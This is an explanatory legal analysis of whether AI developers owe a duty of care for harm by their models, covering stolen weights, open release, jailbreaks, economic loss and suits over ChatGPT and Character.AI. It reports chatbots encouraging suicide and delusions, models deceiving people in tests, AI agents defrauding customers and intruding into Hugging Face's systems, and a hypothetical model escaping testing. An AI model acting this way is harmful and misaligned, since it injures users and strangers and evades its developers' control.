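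Lior thinks the duty to warn might suit AI companies better than therapists in one respect, because therapists have to break a strong promise of confidentiality to warn anyone, while software companies make weaker promises. In the OpenAI case, automated filters had flagged the conversations and employees had reviewed them, so the company did not lack information.

The relationship is still a serious obstacle, because a therapist examines a patient and makes a professional judgement, whereas most people who use a chatbot never deal with anyone at the company. Lior points out that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence. She also expects many false alarms, given how many people use these systems and how common violent talk is online.

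Even an accurate filter can flag far more harmless users than dangerous ones. If a service had 100 million users, 100 of whom were planning violence, a filter that caught all 100 but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would flag about 100,000 harmless people, or a thousand for each dangerous one. Human reviewers could clear many of them, but only by reading many private conversations. Lior worries that a broad duty would encourage companies to spy on their users and let governments misuse what they found.

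A duty based on knowledge could also lead a company to stop monitoring for misuse. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness as a defence when serious harm is already occurring, but a company that monitors little might still be harder to sue than one that monitors well.

The victim in Tarasoff was easy to identify. Someone who plans to attack a power grid or a public place may have no particular victim in mind, and courts differ on whether the duty applies in such cases. The precedent is therefore more useful for threats against a named person than for the large-scale harm that most concerns frontier developers.

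If the company kept supplying a model that was helping a user the company knew to be dangerous, the victim could instead base a claim on the company's own conduct, much as in an entrustment case. The victim might then not need *Tarasoff*. Several pending suits over violence by ChatGPT users may test this distinction.

### Stolen weights

*Stevens*, the anthrax case, is the best precedent for a duty to guard model weights. In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to Florida, New York and Washington. Robert Stevens, who worked for a media company in Florida, inhaled it and died. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute. She claimed that the anthrax had come from one of their laboratories, and that samples had been going missing from the government's laboratory since at least 1992.

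The defendants replied that they had no duty to protect a stranger from an unknown criminal. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case, asked the Florida Supreme Court to decide the point. The Florida court held, by four votes to one, that a laboratory working with such materials owes the general public reasonable care to prevent their theft and release. It reasoned that a person whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" ordinarily has a duty, and that the duty grows with the risk. It also stressed that potential victims could do almost nothing to protect themselves once the anthrax was released.

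Stolen weights resemble stolen anthrax. The owner chose to create and keep something dangerous, outsiders had no say in how it did so, and nobody can easily recover what the thief has taken. If the developer's own tests showed that the model could help people make weapons, the developer would find it hard to call the danger unforeseeable. A widow in Mrs Stevens's position would not have to prove that she was a customer or that the developer had any tie to the thief.

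A developer could argue that its case is different. The court limited its answer to "ultrahazardous" materials, and most of what a frontier model does is harmless. Owners of computer networks can repair weaknesses before an attack, whereas Stevens could not have prepared for the letter. The dissenting judge, Charles Wells, thought the majority had gone too far even with anthrax. He would have applied the law on ultrahazardous activities and limited the duty to people whom the laboratory should have recognised as likely to be injured by contact with the material.

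Courts elsewhere may be less generous to victims. Ramakrishnan, who relies on *Stevens*, also cites *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013). In that case, North Carolina's supreme court said that merely possessing a legal but dangerous object does not bring "automatic liability" when someone else takes it and commits a crime. He thinks courts often recognise a duty when a thief takes something dangerous, at least where the harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe. A model that can help build a biological weapon would meet that condition more easily than one that writes convincing scam emails.

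Model weights can also be stolen while they are being transferred. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer sending a model to a government agency for secret safety tests without reasonable precautions, and a foreign adversary intercepting it. Such transfers are now plausible, since OpenAI has already agreed to install its technology on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. The general duty would cover careless transfer as well as careless storage. It would be harder to say whether the developer had breached that duty, because even good security might not keep out the intelligence service of a large state.

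### Openly released models

A developer that publishes a model's weights chooses to give up control of the model, so it cannot easily describe the release as a failure to act. But because the developer can do little about misuse afterwards, the victim's claim has to concern what the developer did beforehand, mainly its tests and its decision to publish.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepted that developers often cannot monitor open models or keep their safeguards in place, but thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the additional risks. He added that this could change with more capable models. Outside researchers can examine an open model in ways they cannot examine one available only through a company's website. Ramakrishnan adds that open models may weaken the market power of a few large companies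 and spread American technology abroad, although hostile governments can use them too.

A model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers break in and defenders make repairs. In 2024 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described a general consensus among security experts that publishing security tools does more good than harm, partly because attackers will often obtain them anyway. Ramakrishnan treats the effect of AI models on that balance as an open empirical question.

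A court could therefore reasonably find some open releases careless and others not. It would have less reason to exempt all open releases, because an exemption would protect a company that published a dangerous model without testing it and would reward companies for choosing the form of release they cannot reverse.

### Counting the benefits to the public

Ramakrishnan worries that liability for misuse would deprive the public of useful abilities, a concern that applies to every kind of release. He raises it mainly against strict liability, but it also affects how far a duty of care should extend to misuse.

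One of his examples is a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Nearly everyone who asks has a good reason, but a few may use the answer to hurt themselves. If the developer had to pay damages each time someone did, it would have a strong incentive to make the model refuse. Parents and carers would then go without an answer, and they would not appear in any lawsuit. A liability rule could also push companies to serve businesses rather than the public, since vulnerable people are more likely to use a consumer chatbot.

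In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge said that if the profits from a dangerous machine cannot cover the damage it does, the public is better off without the machine. Ramakrishnan answers that markets do not always work this way, and that liability has probably driven some very useful products, such as vaccines, out of the market or reduced their supply.

His approach would require a stronger justification as the danger rises. A company needs little reason to release a model that can spot flaws in simple code, a better one if the model can find them in sophisticated software, and a much better one if it can attack critical infrastructure largely by itself. The benefits might justify release even then, particularly if attackers already have similar tools and defenders do not.

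It is harder to say who should weigh the benefits. A jury would weigh them case by case when deciding breach, while a judge could rely on them to deny a duty for a whole category of claims. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, either by denying a duty or by ruling that no reasonable jury could find carelessness or causation. This puts him closer to those who expect limits than his defence of the general duty might suggest. He still opposes a complete exemption, and gives the example of a developer that fails to install readily available monitoring and so misses strong signs of a user's distress.

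The benefits argument is strongest against a claim that the developer should have withheld a useful ability. It has little force against a claim that the developer stored the weights insecurely, because better security takes nothing away from honest users. A claim that the developer should have monitored users falls in between, because monitoring leaves the model's abilities intact but reduces users' privacy somewhat. A court could therefore give weight to the public's interest and still keep the duty, by examining the particular precaution that the victim says was missing.

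### Whether the crime breaks the causal chain

Even if a court finds that a developer owed a duty, it may decide that the crime, not the developer's carelessness, legally caused the injury. The Florida court treated duty and causation as separate questions. It called duty a "minimal threshold legal requirement for opening the courthouse doors" and said it could not know whether Mrs Stevens would eventually prove her case.

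Goldberg and Zipursky write that the Restatement's drafters wanted to replace an older approach, under which judges looked for the final wrongful act and often excused everyone who had acted earlier. Suppose a train driver carelessly fails to sound the horn, and a careless motorist then pushes another car onto the tracks. Under the older approach, the motorist's act could excuse the train driver, even if the horn would have saved the victim. Section 34 of the Restatement instead limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. Failing to sound the horn is careless because it risks a collision, so the train driver remains liable.

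The limit still excludes liability for some crimes. If a car stalls on the tracks because of a manufacturing fault, and an enraged train driver deliberately runs it down, the manufacturer is not liable, because preventing such attacks is not why manufacturers build reliable cars.

When a user has jailbroken a model (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards), the developer will probably argue that the user's act broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which draws partly on English law, predicts this defence. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a user's malicious prompt can become a superseding cause, which relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability, but a developer may still be partly liable for negligently building a tool that was so easy to exploit.

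Under section 34, the defence depends on what the developer did wrong. If the developer was careless in having weak safeguards, a jailbreak is the danger that better safeguards would have reduced, so the defence fails. If its only fault was failing to check the model's medical advice, and a hacker then used the model to attack a bank, the attack is unrelated to that fault and the defence can succeed. The defence will therefore rarely help a developer that carelessly ignored the kind of misuse that occurred. The older *Restatement (Second)* has a similar rule in section 449.

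Under the Restatement, this is a question for the jury, which can divide responsibility between the criminal and the developer by percentage. States differ on whether the developer must also pay the criminal's share if the criminal cannot. Some judges will still decide the question themselves, as the court did in the fertilizer case.

The victim also has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence claims in the current suits over suicides and a killing to depend on causation. Those disputes may be about a person's state of mind, while a dispute over a cyberattack would be about whether the attacker could have succeeded without the model. Victims may soon find it harder to prove that the attacker needed the model. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted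 that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within a year and a half. If he is right, a developer could argue that the attacker would have done the same damage with a free model.

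## Losses without physical injury or property damage

The general duty of care covers physical injury and property damage. When carelessness causes only financial loss or emotional distress, American courts usually presume that there was no duty and reject the claim unless it fits an exception. Many of the large-scale harms a frontier model could cause, such as fraud or the shutdown of a payment system, would not physically injure most victims or damage their property. Ramakrishnan, who defends the general duty most fully, concedes that existing law has gaps here and wants courts to fill them.

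### The rule against recovery for pure economic loss

Ramakrishnan explains the rule with two famous cases, though he says it is older than either. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the people who had chartered the boat sued for the money they lost while they could not use it. The US Supreme Court rejected their claim because the dock had damaged the owner's property and knew nothing of the owner's contract with them.

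*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) applied the same idea to careless statements. An accounting firm prepared an inaccurate audit report, and a lender relied on it, lent money to the firm's client and lost it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court held that the accountants had no duty of care to the lender. He feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

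The fullest modern explanation is in the California Supreme Court's *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). In October 2015, gas began to escape from a storage facility outside Los Angeles, and the company that ran it took four months to stop the leak. About 15,000 people moved away, and the restaurants, day care centres and shops they had used lost much of their trade. The businesses sued for their lost income. None claimed that the gas had injured anyone or damaged their property, and all seven justices agreed that the company had no duty to protect them from purely economic losses.

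The justices accepted that such losses were foreseeable but had difficulty deciding who could claim. The businesses proposed to include everyone within five miles of the leak, but the court saw no good reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away and not one 5.1 miles away, or to pay a shop but not its employees and suppliers. It also could not find a sensible cutoff date for losses, since the businesses said that trade had still not recovered. A limit based on the evacuation zone might be dangerous, because a ruthless company would then save money by persuading officials to evacuate fewer people.

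The court also cited an argument about insurance from a federal case on a chemical spill. A shop can estimate its losses from a disaster and insure against them, but an insurer can hardly set a premium for a company that might have to compensate a whole region.

The courts decided *Strauss* and *Kuciemba* out of a similar fear of too many claims, but those claimants had suffered bodily harm. California law does not presume a duty to avoid causing purely economic loss, so a judge in such a case does not need to find an exception to the general duty.

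The main exception to the rule is for special relationships. In California, this usually means that the defendant was carrying out a transaction intended to benefit the claimant. An heir can sue a notary who botched a will, and a restaurant could sue a builder hired by its landlord for finishing renovations to the premises late. Few victims of an AI disaster would have this kind of relationship with the developer.

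New Jersey law is more generous to plaintiffs. In *People Express v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), the state's supreme court let an airline sue a railway for income lost when a railway fire closed an airport terminal for twelve hours, because the railway had reason to know that a particular, identifiable group would suffer such losses. That reasoning might help a company if a developer knew its agent would be working in the company's systems. But courts elsewhere have avoided the New Jersey test, and the California justices quoted a scholar who called it "a lonely outpost".

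They called their approach the "least-worst rule", and in a footnote they left open whether the same line-drawing problems arise in cyberspace. Those problems could be worse for a computer attack, which has no physical boundary such as a five-mile radius. But computer records sometimes show exactly whose account was affected and for how long, whereas no one could establish exactly which customers of a martial arts school near the gas leak were affected, or for how long.

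### How much of a disaster the duty would cover

In a hypothetical case, a criminal uses a model to attack the systems that run a large port. The attack causes $80 million in injuries and $120 million in damage to cranes, ships and computers. Importers and shops whose property is untouched lose $3 billion in profits because their goods don't arrive. The general duty would cover at most the $200 million in injuries and property damage, about 6% of the $3.2 billion total. Even for that share, plaintiffs would still have to establish breach and causation, and that the duty covers misuse at all.

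Claimants who can show damage to their own property are in a much better position, because courts allow them to recover the financial loss that follows from it, known as consequential economic loss. Lawyers would therefore look very hard for such damage. If $500 million of the lost profits resulted from damage the attack did to the businesses' own equipment, the duty would cover $700 million of the losses, or about 22%.

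The rule also weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose the attack had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening and the developer could have prevented it for $1 million. The precaution would prevent $3.2 million in expected losses but save the developer only $200,000 in expected damages, so a developer that considered only its own costs would skip it, even if it was certain to lose every valid claim.

These numbers overstate the problem somewhat. Some of the $3 billion would be another business's gain, because a customer who finds one shop empty may buy from a competitor. Lawsuits are also only part of what a disaster costs the company responsible. The gas company told the California Supreme Court that it had spent about $450 million on remedial measures and agreed to pay $120 million to settle with local authorities. But unlike frontier developers, it operated in a heavily regulated industry.

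### Emotional harm

People who are physically injured can normally claim for the distress that follows. Negligence law provides a remedy for distress without physical injury only in narrow circumstances. A claimant may succeed if the defendant's carelessness put her in immediate physical danger, or if she saw it kill a close relative. Courts have also recognised limited duties in a few special relationships, such as the one between an undertaker and the dead person's family.

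Businesses rarely have a duty to protect customers from emotional distress alone. In 2011 a New Jersey court held that a restaurant had no duty to protect vegetarians from the distress of learning that they had eaten meat there. Courts are again worried about unlimited claims. California's courts once decided case by case whether distress was foreseeable, but the results were arbitrary, so the state's supreme court replaced that approach with a strict rule in *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989).

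A family whose child died after a chatbot encouraged suicide can rely on the general duty, because the death is a physical harm. But if a chatbot badly traumatises a child without physically hurting them, the child will usually have no negligence claim under current law.

### The remedial black hole

Ramakrishnan uses the term "remedial black-hole problem" for cases in which nearly everyone would agree that the victim deserves compensation but negligence law gives no basis for it. In one of his examples, a company carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. In another, a chatbot foreseeably holds highly sexualised conversations with an underage user, who suffers severe distress. In a third, a shop uses an AI system to detain suspected shoplifters by locking the doors or sending robots to hold them. The developer has not tested the system properly, and it detains an innocent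 woman who did nothing suspicious.

If human employees had done these things, the victims could have sued for intentional torts, such as deceit or false imprisonment. But the model is not a legal person, and a developer that merely failed to test it did not intend to deceive or imprison anyone. The victims are left with a negligence claim, and the developer can respond that it had no duty to guard against lost money, distress or loss of liberty.

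Ramakrishnan illustrates how odd this is with a stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and starts saying plausible things about the markets, and a listener loses money buying shares on its advice. The trader plainly owes the listener nothing, yet existing doctrine treats the developer of a fraudulent sales agent the same way.

Some scholars would solve the problem by making developers liable for their models as employers are for their staff, a rule called vicarious liability. Ramakrishnan accepts that this would fill many of the gaps, but he thinks it would create new ones. An employer is liable only for what an employee does in the course of the job. If a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation, the fraud falls outside the job. A model that someone has downloaded and runs on his own computer no longer works for its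 developer in any sense. A testing company that grossly failed to check the model for dishonesty may deserve much of the blame, but the rule would not cover it because it was never the model's employer.

Vicarious liability could also encourage the wrong precautions. The developer of a model that is good at hacking might train it to refuse suspicious requests, or might check the identity of everyone who wants to use that ability. If the developer were liable whenever the model itself behaved unreasonably, it would have some reason to prefer refusal training, even if identity checks were safer.

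### A duty based on intentional torts and crimes

Instead, Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a new duty within negligence law. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did the same. The duty would cover the dishonest sales agent and the sexualised chatbot. For the detained shopper, he thinks a general duty not to carelessly deprive people of their liberty might be enough, and a few courts have already considered such a duty.

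He rejects simpler solutions as too broad. Under a general duty not to cause severe distress, a developer might have to compensate users who were heartbroken when it retired their favourite model, as some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o seem to have been. Under a general duty not to enable fraud, people who teach teenagers to code could routinely face lawsuits if their students later used the skill to cheat people online.

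The victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless, though Ramakrishnan's separate malfunction proposal would make that easier.

One of his reasons for the new duty is that developers have promised governments that they will guard against this kind of behaviour, and officials may have held back from regulating them because of those promises. He admits that a victim could seldom show that she had relied on the promises herself, as the law normally requires. This is probably his least persuasive argument, because companies would be slower to make voluntary commitments if courts could later turn them into legal duties.

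His other arguments don't depend on any promise. Courts have created new torts before, including those that protect privacy, when the law clearly lagged behind what most people thought was right. They have also been more willing to protect people from financial loss when those people depended heavily on the defendant's care, as someone talking to a convincing machine arguably does. And the developer created both the agent and its tendency to misbehave, so the developer is more closely connected to the wrong than someone who merely made a fraud possible.

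### The Moore case

Ramakrishnan cites *The Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners, Inc* (2023) as judicial support. In that case, the New York Court of Appeals considered a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised and retained an employee. According to Eron's *NY Employers Face Expanded Liability for Negligent Supervision* (2023), a foundation that had no business relationship with the bank alleged that the employee had swindled it out of $25 million. The New York Appellate Digest reports that the fraud was connected to one of the bank's real deals and that the employee supported it with genuine documents he could access through his job.

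The court let the claim go forward. It held that, if these allegations were true, the bank had a duty to supervise the employee with reasonable care for the foundation's benefit. A dissenting judge objected that this was a textbook case of pure economic loss.

Beaumont explains in *NY Court Expands Employer Liability for Economic Harm Due to Negligent Supervision* that negligent supervision claims in New York had mostly concerned injuries and property damage. The New York decision therefore shows that a court can extend negligence to financial loss when someone the defendant supervises commits fraud.

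The analogy is strongest on warning signs. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known that this employee was especially likely to commit fraud. Davis+Gilbert's *New York Expands Scope of Negligent Supervision and Retention Claims Against Employers* (2023) adds that an employer can be on notice without having seen the same misconduct before. Researchers have already observed frontier models deceiving people in tests, so a developer could hardly argue that nobody had reason to expect fraud.

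The case differs from AI cases in other respects. It concerned one employee and a single victim, whom the law firm describes as a prospective customer, so the court did not face an unlimited number of claims. The bank could supervise or dismiss its employee, but a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer monitor or withdraw the model. In 2001, the same New York court had refused to compensate Manhattan businesses that lost trade when part of an office tower collapsed and closed the surrounding streets. Ramakrishnan does not claim that *Moore* changed that rule, and describes the case only as "some implicit authority" for his idea.

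### Objections to the new duty

Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability still applies, but less strongly. If an AI sales agent told the same lie to a million customers and each lost $2,000, the developer could owe $2 billion. But the claimants would be a definite group, the people the model had deceived. Ramakrishnan would start by protecting those who had reasonably relied on it, and he is unsure whether to protect gullible people too.

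The duty also requires a court to decide how the law would treat a machine's behaviour if a human had done the same. Fraud, for example, involves knowing that a statement is false, or not caring whether it is. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong price, the developer will say that the chatbot made an honest mistake, which would not be fraud in a human. Ayres and Balkin doubt that models have intentions as humans do, but suggest that the law could ascribe intentions to them, much as tort law presumes that people intend the consequences of their acts. Ramakrishnan rejects that doubt because he thinks an agent that pursues goals has intentions in the legally relevant sense. Even if he is right, many cases will be borderline.

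He accepts that some applications would be expensive and legally aggressive. If a model received intimate facts about someone in confidence and then published them, its developer would be liable for carelessness, even though the relevant privacy tort requires a human to have been reckless. He finds the case for liability equally compelling there. He would even consider a duty to customers who lose money because a small business's AI representative made an offer that the business need not honour.

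A cautious judge might prefer to leave liability for these losses to the legislature. The California justices suggested this after the gas leak, noting that state law already lets some people whose living depends on natural resources recover lost profits after an oil spill without proving fault. Ramakrishnan calls his proposals modest extensions of existing law, and they are more modest than the strict liability that courts created for defective products. But until courts adopt them, a developer's existing duty does not cover these losses.

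Even the new duty would probably not help most of the businesses in the port example. They lost $3 billion because of a crime against somebody else, and the model did not deceive them or interfere with anything they owned.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Under these rules, if Hugging Face sued in negligence over the July 2026 intrusion into its systems by OpenAI agents, it might have to explain how an intrusion can count as property damage without physically harming a computer.

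The leading California case is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), decided by the state's Supreme Court. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails over 21 months criticising the company, each to thousands of its employees. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels, an intentional tort that protects movable property. It lost because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. Intel's staff had spent time trying to block the emails, but the court said it would be circular to treat time spent preventing an injury as the injury itself.

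*Hamidi* was not a negligence case, and the justices divided four to three, according to Holland & Knight's *Intel Corporation v. Hamidi* (2003). But a court deciding whether an intrusion damaged Hugging Face's property would probably consult the decision. The table applies the court's reasoning in *Hamidi* to the kinds of cost a company in Hugging Face's position might have.

| Cost | Is it likely to count as property damage? |
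|---|---|
| Repairing damaged software or restoring deleted data | Yes, if the court accepts that data is property |
| Servers that slow down or stop for a measurable time | Yes, as loss of use |
| A little processing power or storage that the intruder used | No, without a measurable loss |
| Staff time and outside experts to investigate the intrusion | Probably not, if nothing was damaged |
| Better security against the next attack | No |
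| Lost customers and reputation | Doubtful, unless they follow from damage or loss of use |
| Copied confidential information | Probably not, if the original is intact |

Hugging Face could argue that its case differs from *Hamidi* because the OpenAI agents broke in, while Hamidi did not break through any security and used the email system for its intended purpose. The court in *Hamidi* accepted that an intruder harms a computer by impairing its "condition, quality, or value", and a server that its owner can no longer trust is arguably worth less until somebody has checked or rebuilt it. If so, some of the investigation would be part of the repair.

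Ramakrishnan is less optimistic about a very similar hypothetical, in which a model repeatedly gets into a company's online database and destroys nothing, but the company must spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Citing *Hamidi*, he says that tort law offers no redress. To provide it, a court would have to base a new duty on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The duty would also have to cover more than the release of an agent, or it would not apply to one that escaped from its developer's own test.

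## What courts have decided in suits against AI developers

The clearest ruling so far on whether an AI company owes a duty of care came in May 2025, in a case about the death of a user. Non-users have since sued OpenAI, including a stalking victim and the families of people killed by ChatGPT users. By late November 2026, no court had issued a reported decision on whether OpenAI owed them a duty.

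An allegation is one side's account of the facts, and a motion is a request that the judge may deny, so neither changes the law. But OpenAI's motions show which limits on the duty its lawyers think a court might accept.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had spent ten months talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI, mostly ones that imitated *Game of Thrones* characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, grew withdrawn and gave up basketball. His parents confiscated his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found the phone, and one of the chatbots encouraged him to "come home" to it. He killed himself moments afterwards.

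Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In January 2025 Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output and that the app was not a product. It also argued that Garcia had not alleged "a cognizable legal duty", according to Rinkerman's summary of the motion.

On 21 May 2025, Conway granted the defendants' motions only in part and rejected the argument about duty. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app to the public and were in a position to control that risk. She added that the complaint was full of allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers.

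In that passage, the duty comes from the release itself, as it would under the first of the three views. This reasoning also fits Florida law as the state's supreme court stated it in *Stevens*, the anthrax case. A judge applying Arizona law, which does not presume a duty, would have needed further reasoning to find one.

Conway's ruling on Google matters to frontier developers because Google did not run the app. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies' founders had first built the underlying technology as Google engineers, that Google had refused to release their earlier model because of its safety and fairness policies, and that Google later supplied the company with computing power. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway let Garcia proceed with claims that Google was liable as a component maker and for aiding and abetting.

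Developers can cite *O'Neil v. Crane* as a precedent limiting component makers' liability, but the component in that case was not defective. Garcia alleged that the model was defective and that Google had played a substantial part in building it into the app. A frontier developer that only sells access to a non-defective model could still rely on *O'Neil*, but one that helps its customer build the product would face a greater risk of liability.

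In July 2025, Conway denied the defendants' request for an immediate appeal. On 7 January 2026, the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed her ruling, and no jury decided whether the companies had been careless or whether the app had caused the boy's death.

### From users to strangers

Setzer was a paying customer who chatted with the company's own software for months. No third party committed a crime, and only one person died. Conway therefore had no reason to consider the arguments that have persuaded other courts to limit the duty of care, such as the number of possible claimants or the rule that people generally need not protect one another from criminals.

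Conway's words could still cover someone who never used the app. If an attacker used a model to help disable a hospital's systems, the hospital would quote her passage about creating a foreseeable risk. But a judge who wanted to limit the duty could answer that Conway was writing about the app's users and did not decide who else could sue.

The ruling also has little formal authority. Conway was a federal trial judge applying Florida law, so other judges, including those in Florida's own courts, don't have to follow her. She also had to accept Garcia's allegations as true. If the evidence had later shown that the defendants knew much less than Garcia claimed, they could have raised the question again at summary judgment.

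The law professor Eric Goldman was cautious about the decision for a similar reason. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he suggested that early wins like this one might "offer false hope" to claimants, though he also thought their lawyers might overrun the AI industry. A defence-side article on Mondaq, from early 2026, concluded that courts had not adopted "a generalized duty or defect theory" for AI. That conclusion is fair if it refers to a duty to everyone a model might endanger. But Conway accepted that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty, and companies could no longer assume that a judge would dismiss such a claim for lack of any duty.

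### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His family's lawyers say that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions, including the belief that his mother was spying on him. The deaths led to two suits against OpenAI, one of them on behalf of Adams, who was not a ChatGPT user.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco's state court in 2025. About three weeks later, the representative of Soelberg's estate sued in the city's federal court. The bank's case is the better test of the general duty. The bank alleges that Adams died because of what the model told someone else, and OpenAI had no contract with her. The alleged harm is physical, so the limits on claims for financial loss and distress do not apply.

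The reported ruling came in the Soelberg estate's federal suit, which OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause because the state case covered the same events. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that his decision concerned the *Colorado River* doctrine, which sometimes allows a federal court to defer to a parallel state case. He did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to either of the people who died.

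Part of his reasoning is still relevant. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as saying that whether the model encouraged delusions and third-party harm in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. He was assessing how far the two cases overlapped. But if the questions are separate, a finding for the user would not automatically help the third party, even where both died on the same day because of the same conversations.

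### The coordinated California cases

The bank's suit is now part of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) in San Francisco Superior Court, also known as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve state cases against OpenAI. Coordination lets one judge manage similar suits from several counties. The lawyers who asked for it described the first eight cases as being about consumers whom ChatGPT had injured or killed, so the bank's claim is for a non-user while most of the others are by or for users.

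OpenAI supported coordination. The bank opposed it, as did the father in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. Their reasons may have been practical, since a large proceeding can delay an individual case. Murphy's order did not decide the merits, but it paused every case until the courts had assigned a trial judge. During the pause, OpenAI could not ask for dismissal on the ground that it had no duty.

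Coordinating the cases could eventually make a ruling on duty more important. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* confirms that the cases will proceed together in San Francisco, and Murphy's order assigns any review to one district of the California Court of Appeal. If that court published a decision on duty, trial courts statewide would have to follow it unless another appellate decision conflicted with it. The petitioners noted that there was very little appellate authority on injuries from chatbots.

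According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the basic questions were still open in May 2026, including whether ChatGPT is a product, whether Section 230 protects OpenAI, and whether the First Amendment covers the model's output. OpenAI had called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. If the court agrees, the claimants could lose their product liability claims, and the general duty of care would matter more. But OpenAI would then find it harder to rely on the doubts several justices expressed in *Gilead*, because that case concerned manufacturers.

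Some claimants also base a duty on what lawyers call a voluntary undertaking. They argue that a company that sets up safety teams and publicly promises to protect its users takes on an obligation to do so carefully. According to the Mondaq article, courts have not accepted such a duty based on general statements about safety, and much will depend on exactly what the company promised and who relied on it. The theory would probably help users more than strangers such as Adams, who could hardly have relied on a promise that OpenAI made to its customers.

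Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expected them to join the proceeding.

### Doe v. OpenAI

In April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe brought another non-user claim in state court in San Francisco. She says that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write clinical-looking reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous. He sent these to her family, friends and colleagues and threatened to kill her.

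Her allegations about what OpenAI knew are unusually specific. She says that its automated system flagged his account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it, but that an employee restored it the next day. In November she reported him to OpenAI, which allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised to act and then did nothing.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes the plaintiff's claim that OpenAI had a duty to her "and other foreseeable victims" to be careful about whom it allowed to use ChatGPT. She bases this claim on negligent entrustment, which depends on what the supplier knew about the particular person. If her account is true, OpenAI had the user's name, his victim's complaint and its own reviewer's file.

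Judge Harold Kahn granted Doe an early order against OpenAI on 13 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), he told the company to keep the alleged stalker's account suspended until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order, and to give Doe's lawyers copies of the man's chat logs within days. OpenAI says it had already suspended the account on 8 April, so that part of the order changed little. The logs could help Doe more, because claimants seldom see a company's evidence so early.

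A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are until the court can examine the dispute properly. It does not establish that OpenAI had a duty to Doe or that it breached one.

Her case may also be a poor test of the general duty. She mostly describes distress and damage to her reputation, and negligence law does not usually compensate for distress without physical injury. According to the Mondaq article, a federal court in New York similarly dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings in December 2025 because the state's product liability law required physical injury. If Doe lost for that reason, the decision would have little bearing on a claim by someone whom a user had shot.

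### The shooting at Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman opened fire at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, who represents the estate of Tiru Chabba, one of the people killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in Florida in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions and gave him information about weapons and about when the campus would be busiest. Her claims against OpenAI include negligence, gross negligence and negligent entrustment.

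The suit combines two accusations that raise different questions of duty. Joshi says that the model helped Ikner plan the attack, which would make OpenAI a contributor to the danger. She also says that OpenAI had no way to pass alarming conversations to a person who could have alerted the police. The second accusation is that OpenAI failed to stop someone else's crime, and courts are much more willing to find no duty in such cases.

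In September 2026, OpenAI mainly defended itself against the second accusation. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports that the company argued it had no means of knowing about the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Even if a judge agreed, Joshi could still pursue the claim that the model actively helped the gunman.

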